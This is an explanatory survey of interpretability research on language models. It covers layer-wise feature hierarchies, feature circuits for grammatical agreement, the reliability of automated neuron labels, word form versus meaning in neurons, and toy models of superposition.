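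The retest also found the redundancy that Donnelly and Roegiest had found for sentiment. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. A sparse probe is penalized for each weight it uses, so when two neurons carry nearly the same signal, it tends to keep only one, and small differences in the data can determine which. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the general-knowledge questions and retrained the probe, the overlap between the selected sets averaged 0.47, where 1 means identical sets. At that overlap, two sets of ten neurons would share six or seven.

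Some neurons were more stable. One in layer 16 appeared across datasets and in both Gemma 3 and MedGemma. MedGemma was developed from Gemma 3, so this is weaker evidence than a match between independently trained models would be.

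## Whether language models build features in layers as image networks do

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for word pairs in the early layers of language models, and neurons for French or Go code mostly in the middle layers. This looks a little like the order in image networks, where curve detectors come before dog-head detectors. If language models build features in the same way, their first layers should process spelling and pieces of words, and later layers should process whole words and phrases, then grammar, then meaning, and finally predict the next word.

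Evidence for such an order may support any of three claims:

- **Readability.** A probe can read simple properties of the text from earlier layers than complex ones.
- **Occurrence.** Units or directions that respond to simple properties are more common in early layers, and those that respond to complex properties are more common in later layers.
- **Construction.** The model computes its later features from its earlier ones, as InceptionV1 computes a car from windows and wheels.

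The layers form a hierarchy in the full sense only if the model builds later features from earlier ones. A model could have a noun detector in layer 2 and a sports detector in layer 10 without the sports detector using the noun detector.

### Why the comparison with images is loose

In a simple convolutional network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. In a transformer, the residual stream that enters layer 10 is the original encoding of the token plus everything the first nine layers added. A neuron in layer 10 can therefore use the original token directly.

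A transformer also has no receptive field that grows from layer to layer, because attention in the first layer can already bring in information from any earlier word. In InceptionV1, by contrast, a first-layer unit responds only to a small patch of the image.

An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a class such as "tench", whereas a language model takes in tokens and predicts another token. The language model's features may become more abstract over some of its layers, but the last layers have to turn them back into particular words.

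### The order in which information becomes readable

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) looked for an order in which the layers of 24-layer BERT process language. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained probes for eight tasks, such as naming a word's part of speech. Each probe received only the activations for the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

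For each task, they trained one probe on the input encoding alone, another that could also use layer 1, another that could use layers 1 and 2, and so on. The gain from layer l is

Δ_l = score(l) − score(l − 1)

and the "expected layer" of a task is the average layer, weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ l · Δ_l / Σ Δ_l

For example, if the score rises by 6 points at layer 1 and by 2 points at layer 10, the expected layer is (6 · 1 + 2 · 10) / 8 = 3.25.

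Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer version of BERT showed the same general order.

The order held on average but not for every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. After identifying Toronto as the thing being "smoked", they relabelled it as an organisation, in this case a sports team. Information about the word's role in the sentence thus seems to have corrected the simpler classification of the name.

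In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) argued that even the average order is doubtful. A task that gains one point at each of the 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5. A high expected layer can therefore mean that the information is spread across the layers rather than added mainly in late ones. In Tenney's results, the largest gain came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. The tasks about meaning had the most evenly spread gains.

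Tenney and colleagues had also used a second measure, based on how heavily a probe with access to every layer relied on each layer. Niu and colleagues found that the expected layer had a correlation of 0.93 with the supposed order of the tasks, but the second measure's correlation was only 0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks.

Niu and colleagues then reanalysed another study of BERT, by Jawahar and colleagues, with ten tasks sorted into surface properties, grammar and meaning. The rank correlation between a task's level and its best layer was 0.60, but it fell to 0.27 without the two surface tasks, which concern sentence length and which words a sentence contains. Their own new probe gave a similar result, with correlations of 0.50 for all the tasks and 0.13 without the surface ones.

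The evidence for readability is therefore fairly good for surface properties, but weak for grammar coming before meaning. Studies of other models are also mixed. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports that a Dutch BERT and a multilingual BERT follow roughly the usual order, but that information is more spread out across layers than the best layer for each task suggests. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) only partially confirms that grammar precedes meaning in large language models. According to work cited in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), newer models such as Llama may move from surface properties to abstract ones earlier than older models.

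Even if features appeared in a clear order across a language model's layers, that would not show that the model builds later features from earlier ones. As Tenney and colleagues acknowledge, finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

### Neurons for last words and neurons for topics

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) looked at single neurons instead of whole layers. They picked ten MLP neurons at random from each layer of a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles, and found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then described any pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25 and classified it as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

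The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows.

As a check that didn't rely on human judgement, Geva and colleagues deleted the last word from the texts that most activated each of 100 neurons per layer. This changed the activations less in upper layers than in lower ones, so neurons in upper layers depend less on the last word. This alone doesn't show that they respond to meaning, because they could be responding to particular words earlier in the text.

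This is the most direct evidence for occurrence, but it has weaknesses. Only one student examined each neuron, looking only at its strongest activations. The students also found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which means many neurons did not have one clear meaning.

The neurons' outputs also changed with depth. Geva and colleagues compared the token that each neuron's output favours most with the token that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% by chance. So a small share of late neurons both detect a pattern and promote a word that follows it.

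Other models also have more neurons tied to particular output tokens in their later layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) counted prediction neurons, which raise the probability of particular tokens, and suppression neurons, which lower it, in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle layers and were most common about 85% of the way through the network. In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumbered them.

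Early layers seem to join pieces of words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier evidence that these layers combine the tokens of a name such as "Beats Music" into one representation. Lad and colleagues found an attention head in an early layer of Pythia that moves information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to its last piece.

### Skipping and swapping layers

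GPT-2 and Pythia models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy when Lad and colleagues removed a single layer or swapped two neighbouring ones. If each layer built its features from those of the layer before, removing a layer from the middle should have disabled everything after it. Removing or moving the first layer did ruin the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than removal.

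The swaps are the more informative test of construction. If two neighbouring layers compute f and g, they normally turn the stream x into

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

and after a swap they turn it into

x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

If neither layer uses what the other adds, both expressions equal x + f(x) + g(x), and the swap changes nothing. Most swaps have little effect, which suggests that neighbouring middle layers depend little on each other. A layer could still depend on features from several layers earlier, because these remain in the stream.

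From these results, the neuron counts and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features from context | Probes improve, but the predicted next token hardly does |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate tokens | Prediction neurons appear |
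| Residual sharpening | Removes features that are no longer useful and adjusts confidence | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

They call the evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy. The stages also describe averages over many tokens, and a particular kind of token may not follow them.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested dependence between layers more directly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer while the model processed school mathematics problems, and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. If layer l normally adds c_l to the stream and adds c̄_l after the skip, the relative change is

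‖c_l − c̄_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers' outputs considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but still affected the prediction of the next token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half may build features on top of one another, while the second half mostly adjusts the prediction. They also found that layers which build on each other's output are not always close together, which would help explain why swapping neighbouring layers does little harm.

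They then tested whether harder problems use more layers, as they should if the model solves each step and passes the result to later layers. The computation did not shift to later layers for questions that link more facts or for more difficult mathematics problems. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same division between early and late layers across model sizes, and that models use no more of their layers as tasks get harder, from everyday language to competition mathematics.

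These experiments support the view that language models build features layer by layer in the first half of the model. But they show only that a later layer as a whole depends on an earlier one, and don't identify which features connect the two.

### Following a plural from noun to verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced grammatical number from feature to feature. To continue "The men that the dog sees" correctly, a model has to choose "are" over "is", although the nearest noun is singular. They studied this choice in the smallest Pythia model, which has six layers and 70 million parameters, using sparse autoencoders trained on the output of every attention and MLP layer.

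Their prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They looked for features with clearly different activations in the two versions, then tested what each feature affects. In the plural sentence, they set a feature on the subject noun to its value from the singular sentence and measured how far a later feature moved:

strength = (patched − plural) / (singular − plural)

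Suppose the later feature is normally 10 in the plural sentence and 2 in the singular one. If the change lowers it from 10 to 4, the strength is (4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.75. They applied the same formula to the model's preference for singular verbs, which they calculated from 367 pairs such as "is" and "are".

The tests revealed a chain of features:

1. The encoding of a token such as " men" already contains features for plural nouns, before any layer has processed it.
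2. The first MLP layer adds further plural features to the noun.
3. Attention carries the information to the last token of the prompt, where it activates features for plural verbs.
4. These features raise the scores of plural verbs and, more importantly, suppress a signal that favours singular verbs by default.

The connection between one plural-noun feature in the first MLP layer and one plural-verb feature in the last attention layer had an average strength of 0.75. One attention head accounted for 56% of this connection. In longer sentences, part of the information passed indirectly through the word after the noun, such as "that".

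This detour also explains some of the model's mistakes. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the model copies a plural feature from "boys" onto the words that follow. Removing this feature from "mother" increased the model's preference for a singular verb.

This is good evidence that the model builds later features from earlier ones, because changing an earlier feature changed a later one as well as the choice of verb. But the chain mostly carries one piece of information to where the model uses it and converts it into a preference for certain words, rather than combining several simple features into a complex one, as the car detector does. It also doesn't fit the expected order very well, since a grammatical property is available before the first layer.

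Solinsky and Pakhomov also could not explain why attention selects the subject rather than another noun. They removed features one at a time from the part of the attention mechanism that determines which words it attends to. Removal weakened the connection by more than half for about 11% of the features, but also for nearly 12% of random directions.

The analysis of the larger Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b covered only the plural features in the token encodings. In Llama, setting the main plural feature to the value it has in the singular moved the model's verb preference 33% to 88% of the way from plural to singular, depending on the type of sentence. These results confirm only the start of the chain in larger models.

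The features in the chain are directions across many units rather than single neurons. Arora and colleagues controlled verb agreement with about a hundred MLP neurons, showing that researchers can also trace such circuits in single neurons. The neurons they list do not become steadily more abstract with depth. One in layer 19 responds to chemical production, while one in layer 31 responds to words such as "then" and "also", which would make sense if the last layers return to particular words.

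Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a clearer case of building one concept from another in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal step that represents Texas, which the question does not mention, and were able to manipulate it. The model therefore computes an intermediate concept instead of relying only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

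A model could work out "Texas" and then "Austin" within the layers it uses for every question, so this result may not conflict with the finding by Csordás and colleagues that questions with more steps do not use more layers. The two teams also studied different models. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, the later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. Transformers can therefore build later steps on earlier ones in successive layers, even if large language models do this less than their number of layers would permit.

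## How labels for language neurons are tested, and how they fail

Geva and colleagues had graduate students describe 160 neurons. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 307,200 MLP neurons, far too many to describe this way. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short label for each one and to test how well the label predicts the neuron's activations.

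### Writing and scoring a label

The method has four steps for each neuron:

1. It runs GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of short texts and picks out those that activate the neuron most.
2. GPT-4 reads these texts, with the activation at each token, and writes a label such as "days of the week".
3. In a separate run, GPT-4 receives only the label and a set of texts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. A model in this role is a simulator.
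4. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activity, and a score of 0 means that they are unrelated to it. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. OpenAI's post about the same work, *language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but that most of these well-explained neurons are not very interesting. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) notes that scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply for larger models.

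Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score, which tests whether the predicted activations can stand in for the real ones:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D(predicted) is how much GPT-2's output changes when the predicted activations replace the neuron's real ones, and D(average) is how much it changes when the neuron's average activation is used instead. The score is 1 if the predicted activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. This score takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Neither score tests whether the label describes the neuron's effect on the output.

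### Better labels, and several labels per neuron

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neurons in this model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, so they labelled the two separately for each neuron. One neuron has negative activations in texts about the Pacific Northwest and positive ones in texts that mention the East Coast.

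The most effective change was to generate many labels and keep the highest-scoring one. For a neuron that responds to the letters "ab" inside words, one candidate label mentioned technical information and official documents and scored 0.01. Another listed word fragments such as "ab" and "stab" and scored 0.86.

On 100 neurons, the automatic labels averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels by a human expert, who was one of the researchers. But the simulator had been trained on similar automatic labels. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the automatic labels still scored slightly higher, averaging 0.38 to the expert's 0.34. Both averages fell, so scores depend on the simulator as well as the label. That makes it hard to say how much of the improvement over 0.151 comes from better labels, particularly as the two projects studied different models and texts.

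A neuron may be best described by the model it belongs to. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained for this task describe their own internal features better than other models do, even more capable ones.

No single label can be accurate for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each neuron several labels. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of the texts that activate the neuron, then splits them into single conditions. A clustering program groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o rewrites one label per group up to five times, guided by the scores of earlier versions.

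They applied this method to 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. It produced an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, but 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Average scores were about 0.05 to 0.10 higher than with the same method without rewriting the labels. Because both versions used the same method, this doesn't show that several labels predict a neuron better than one good label.

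The number of labels a neuron receives is also an unreliable count of its meanings. One Llama neuron ended up with six labels, all about programming. Two of them, the symbol "#" at the start of a Python comment and the first character of a comment line, usually refer to the same thing in Python. GPT-4o had also described the neuron as responding to words about calculation, but none of the six final labels mentions calculation.

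### One unit, three collections of text

A label can also depend on which texts the researchers used. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated units in BERT's last layer. For unit 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and given the unit a misleading label.

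To find out how common this is, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or randomly chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Across four collections, the units averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, each collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, and BERT represents the collections in separate regions of its activation space. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together within a region, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to have something in common. Third, people see patterns that aren't there, and some of the annotators found them far more often than others.

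Some units did behave consistently. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a unit's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. For about 1.6% of unit-word pairs, the word became steadily more frequent with higher activation in all four collections, or steadily less frequent in all four, which would almost never happen by chance.

The units in this study are coordinates of BERT's final output for a sentence, not MLP neurons. Like coordinates of the residual stream, they need not mean anything individually, so it is unsurprising that random directions seemed just as meaningful. MLP neurons may be more meaningful than random directions. The warning about using only one collection of text applies to them too, because a label based only on Quora questions is weak evidence of how a neuron responds to novels.

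### Do labels predict activations?

Even within one collection, a wrong label can get a high score. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test texts contain five such cases and one "bus stop" among several hundred other words. A simulator given the label "the word 'stop'" would predict six activations, five of them correctly, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations would be about 0.91.

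Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show that a wrong label can even get a perfect score. OpenAI scored each label on ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the test texts. If 1% of texts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

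1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

so the random texts would fail to reveal the error about 95% of the time.

Huang and colleagues therefore chose test sentences to expose such errors. Roughly 1,700 of OpenAI's labels, about the best 0.6%, had scores of at least 0.8, and they tested 300 of these. For each label, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. If the label was right, the neuron should be active on all of them. They also searched a large collection of text for whatever activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether it fit the label.

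On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the phrases that fit their labels (precision), and 50% of what activated them fit the labels (recall). The average F1 score was 0.56. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Another, labelled as responding to four-digit years, was active on 1959 but not on 2003.

The test is strict in counting any activation above zero. GPT-4 wrote the labels from each neuron's strongest activations, and OpenAI claimed only that high-scoring labels account for most of a neuron's behaviour in that range. Some of the unexplained activations may be weak. But weak activations don't explain the low precision, since a neuron for days of the week should respond at least weakly to Thursday.

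Many labels are also too vague to test exactly. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether a neuron with that label should respond to pasta.

### Do labels predict effects?

A second test examined whether a neuron affects the model's output as its label predicts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation on the second prompt with its activation on the first should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Huang and colleagues measured how often such swaps produced the expected answer in tasks involving numbers, verbs, expressions of time, and places.

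They found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough. Since other neurons may carry the same information, they also swapped groups of neurons chosen by label, at random, or by how closely their activations followed the relevant words in the test prompts. Groups chosen by label did about as well as random ones, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Groups chosen by activation did much better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

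Using OpenAI's labels to choose which neurons to edit would therefore have worked little better than choosing at random, even though the task was possible with the same neurons. But the successful groups still contained hundreds of neurons, which counts against the idea that each concept has its own neuron.

Newer tests focus more on a feature's effects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a score based on changing a feature and examining the result. This approach explains some features that other methods miss. Still, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) found in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that most automated scores remain correlational.

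### Spelling or meaning

A label usually names a meaning, but the neuron may be responding to a word's form, that is, to the word itself whatever it means. A neuron that is active on "bank" in articles about money could easily get the label "financial institutions". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, separated the two possibilities by comparing pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

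| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (money) and "lender" | "bank" (money) and "dance" |

The researchers used 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different meanings, taken from text in which people had marked each word's meaning. For every sentence, they recorded the MLP activations at the ambiguous word, then measured how similar the activations were within each pair of sentences.

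The study covered nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion. In all nine, pairs that shared only a word had more similar activations than pairs that shared only a meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared a meaning.

To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

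If a shared word raises the similarity by f and a shared meaning raises it by m, and the two effects simply add up, this becomes

R = (f − m) / (f + m)

R is then 1 if only the word matters, 0 if word and meaning matter equally, and −1 if only the meaning matters. The two effects were roughly additive in the models tested. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share of the combined effect, f / (f + m), fell from about 87% to 65%.

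R also fell from the early layers to the middle ones in the other models, but it did not always keep falling through the last layer. In ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, R dropped from 0.69 to 0.25 halfway through the network and then rose to 0.54. R stayed above zero in every layer of every model.

The design favours word form in some ways. The activations come from the position of the word itself, where the model has just received it as input. GPT-2 and LLaMA also use only the preceding words as context, so in a sentence that begins "The bank", nothing yet indicates which kind of bank is meant. Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, which makes the effect of shared meaning look smaller. The results are good evidence about activations at the word itself, but meaning may matter more at later positions.

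### Removing neurons for one meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for neurons that distinguish a word's two meanings. They called a neuron sense-selective if its average activations for the two meanings differed by more than two standard deviations, and sense-blind if they differed by less than half of one. Fewer than 1% of neurons in GPT-2 were sense-selective. Without using information about meaning, they also identified neurons that respond reliably to one word and not to others. About 67% of these word-form detectors were sense-blind, and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

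To test the neurons' effects, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their averages. The table shows how much this changed GPT-2's perplexity, which rises as the model predicts a text less well, averaged over 53 words:

| Neurons removed | Sentences with meaning A | Sentences with meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
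| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the neurons for meaning B clearly did more damage to sentences with that meaning. The result for meaning A is much less convincing because removing random neurons changed perplexity more, though in the opposite direction. In a separate test, GPT-2 favoured words that suited the correct meaning 73% of the time. Removing sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for sense-blind neurons.

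They also removed directions instead of neurons, choosing the directions in which the activations for words differed most from those for their synonyms. Removing 20 of these directions from GPT-2's activations reduced the gap between the same-word and same-meaning similarities from 0.119 to 0.047, and removing 50 reversed it. This suggests that much of the information about word form lies in a small part of the activation space. However, the paper also lists changes in the two similarities that would have widened the gap, so some of these figures probably have the wrong sign.

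### Two opposite mistakes

Confusing form with meaning can make a neuron look more or less like a concept detector than it is. If nearly all the texts that most strongly activate a "bank" neuron are about money, the label "financial institutions" will predict its activations well, and the neuron will seem to represent a concept. Testing it on sentences about lenders that don't use the word "bank", and on sentences about the bank of a river, would show that it responds to the word rather than the concept.

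If a neuron's top texts include some about money and some about rivers, the neuron will seem to have two unrelated meanings. Researchers might then take it as superposition, although it responds consistently to a single word. In Ait Hou and Hwa's test, about 57% of the pairs of texts that activated apparently polysemantic neurons shared a word rather than involving different concepts. The test used only words with several meanings, so the proportion in ordinary text may be much lower.

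Labels for sparse autoencoder features can be misleading in similar ways. One feature of GPT-2 has an automatic label about intensifying adjectives and adverbs, but it is active on 47.5% of inputs. For 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", it responds about equally to both meanings of the word. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form. But the feature responds to so many different words that it can't identify any one of them, so "word form" may be as misleading as the original label.

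Word form also explains only some of the neurons that seem to have several meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity for the effect of word form. After the correction, 6.5% of the neurons that the measure had flagged in one middle layer of GPT-2 no longer counted as polysemantic, and the average across layers was 10.4%. Ait Hou and Hwa call this a conservative estimate because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. But shared spelling could not explain a neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found, which responds to both "prime factors" and German words beginning with "Schönhe".

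## Why one neuron carries several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties of the input. The standard example is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 (unit 55 in layer mixed4e), which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues found that the unit's visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately, rather than some subtle property they share, such as a pair of round shapes. Neuroscientists usually call a similar idea "mixed selectivity", according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022).

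### One weight, many possible connections

Polysemantic units make circuits hard to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately.

Suppose that 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, has a positive weight to a later unit that responds to kittens and trucks. That single weight covers six possible connections. Three make sense, because cat faces and cat legs are evidence for kittens, and car fronts are evidence for trucks. The other three, such as the one from cat legs to trucks, make no sense but share the same weight. The weight from a window unit to a car unit is easier to interpret because it covers only one connection.

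A researcher can often resolve the ambiguity for a particular photograph by checking whether it shows a cat or a car, but the ambiguity remains when the question is what the weight does in general. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes this kind of interference as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model.

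### A car feature spread over dog units

InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in layer mixed4c, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs.

An invented example shows how later layers could still tell the two apart. Suppose that four units each respond to a different kind of dog with an activation of 1, and that a car activates all four at 0.5. A later unit can detect cars by computing

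car = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ − 1.2)

A car gives 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. A single dog gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into zero. Another unit can detect the first kind of dog by computing

dog₁ = ReLU(u₁ − (u₂ + u₃ + u₄) / 3)

This is 1 for that dog and 0 for a car. The four units therefore carry five features. The scheme fails when two different kinds of dog appear together, because their activations also add up to 2, which activates the car detector.

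Olah and colleagues called this arrangement superposition. They think it frees units for more important tasks and works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They also argue that the mixing is in some sense deliberate, because the network had a clean car unit one layer earlier, so the mixed units don't simply reflect a failure to separate cars from dogs. This is a reasonable inference from one circuit, but it doesn't show how common such mixing is or what causes it.

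### A toy model of superposition

The idea is hard to test in a real network because nobody has a complete list of the network's features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore invented the features and trained small networks to store them.

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then restore it:

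h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, which is a column of W. To restore the feature, the network measures how far h extends along that direction, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the loss

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over many inputs. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so errors on important features cost more.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were sparser. When the features were always present, it gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

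Without the ReLU, such a network never stores more features than it has dimensions. Its loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum is the error from leaving features out. The second is the error from interference, which occurs when two directions overlap and one feature changes the reading of another. In this linear network, interference always adds more error than representing an extra feature removes.

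The ReLU changes the second sum. If only feature i is present, with a value of 1, the interference becomes

Σ_{j≠i} Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The ReLU removes negative overlaps, so they no longer cause errors. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive overlaps, but it weakens the features that are present.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

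W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between any two of them is −0.5. With no bias, the network restores the features as follows:

| Features present | Reading before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single feature comes back perfectly, but two features together come back at half strength because each subtracts 0.5 from the other's reading. If all three are equally strong, their directions cancel and h is zero, as if none were present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder could tell these two cases apart.

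If the two dimensions are two neurons, both are polysemantic, because each of the three features changes the first neuron's value, and features 2 and 3 also change the second's.

### Why packing pays when features are rare

Suppose each of the three features is present with probability p, independently of the others, and has a value of 1 when present. A network that stores two features perfectly and treats the third as always absent has an average squared error of p.

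The packed network makes no error when at most one feature is present. When exactly two are present, each is off by 0.5, for a total squared error of 0.5. When all three are present, the error is 3. The average is therefore

3p²(1 − p) · 0.5 + p³ · 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

If each feature is present 1% of the time, the error is about 0.00015 for the packed network and 0.01 for the one that drops a feature. If each is present half the time, the errors are 0.56 and 0.5, so packing does worse. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature occurs, but packing causes one only when features occur together, which becomes much rarer as each feature becomes less common.

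Shi and colleagues make the same comparison for two features in one dimension, where the error is 2p² with packing and p without it. They also show that the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore score badly on a feature that the next layer can recover well using a ReLU, so a low score does not prove that the feature is missing.

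A large layer has room for many features. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The tighter limit is on how many features are present at once. According to a result that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear decoder can recover every combination of up to k features, to a fixed accuracy, if the number of dimensions is proportional to

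k² · log d

where d is the total number of features. Doubling d barely changes the requirement, but doubling k roughly quadruples it.

### Which features share

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how sparse both features were and how important the second was. The second feature could be left out, share the dimension or take it over, and the change from one outcome to another was abrupt. According to Shi and colleagues, the toy model in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) has the same three outcomes, although it uses a different loss. Important features get their own dimensions, unimportant ones are left out, and some of those in between share dimensions. However, the features form different geometric patterns in the two models, so the triangles and pentagons may not appear in real networks.

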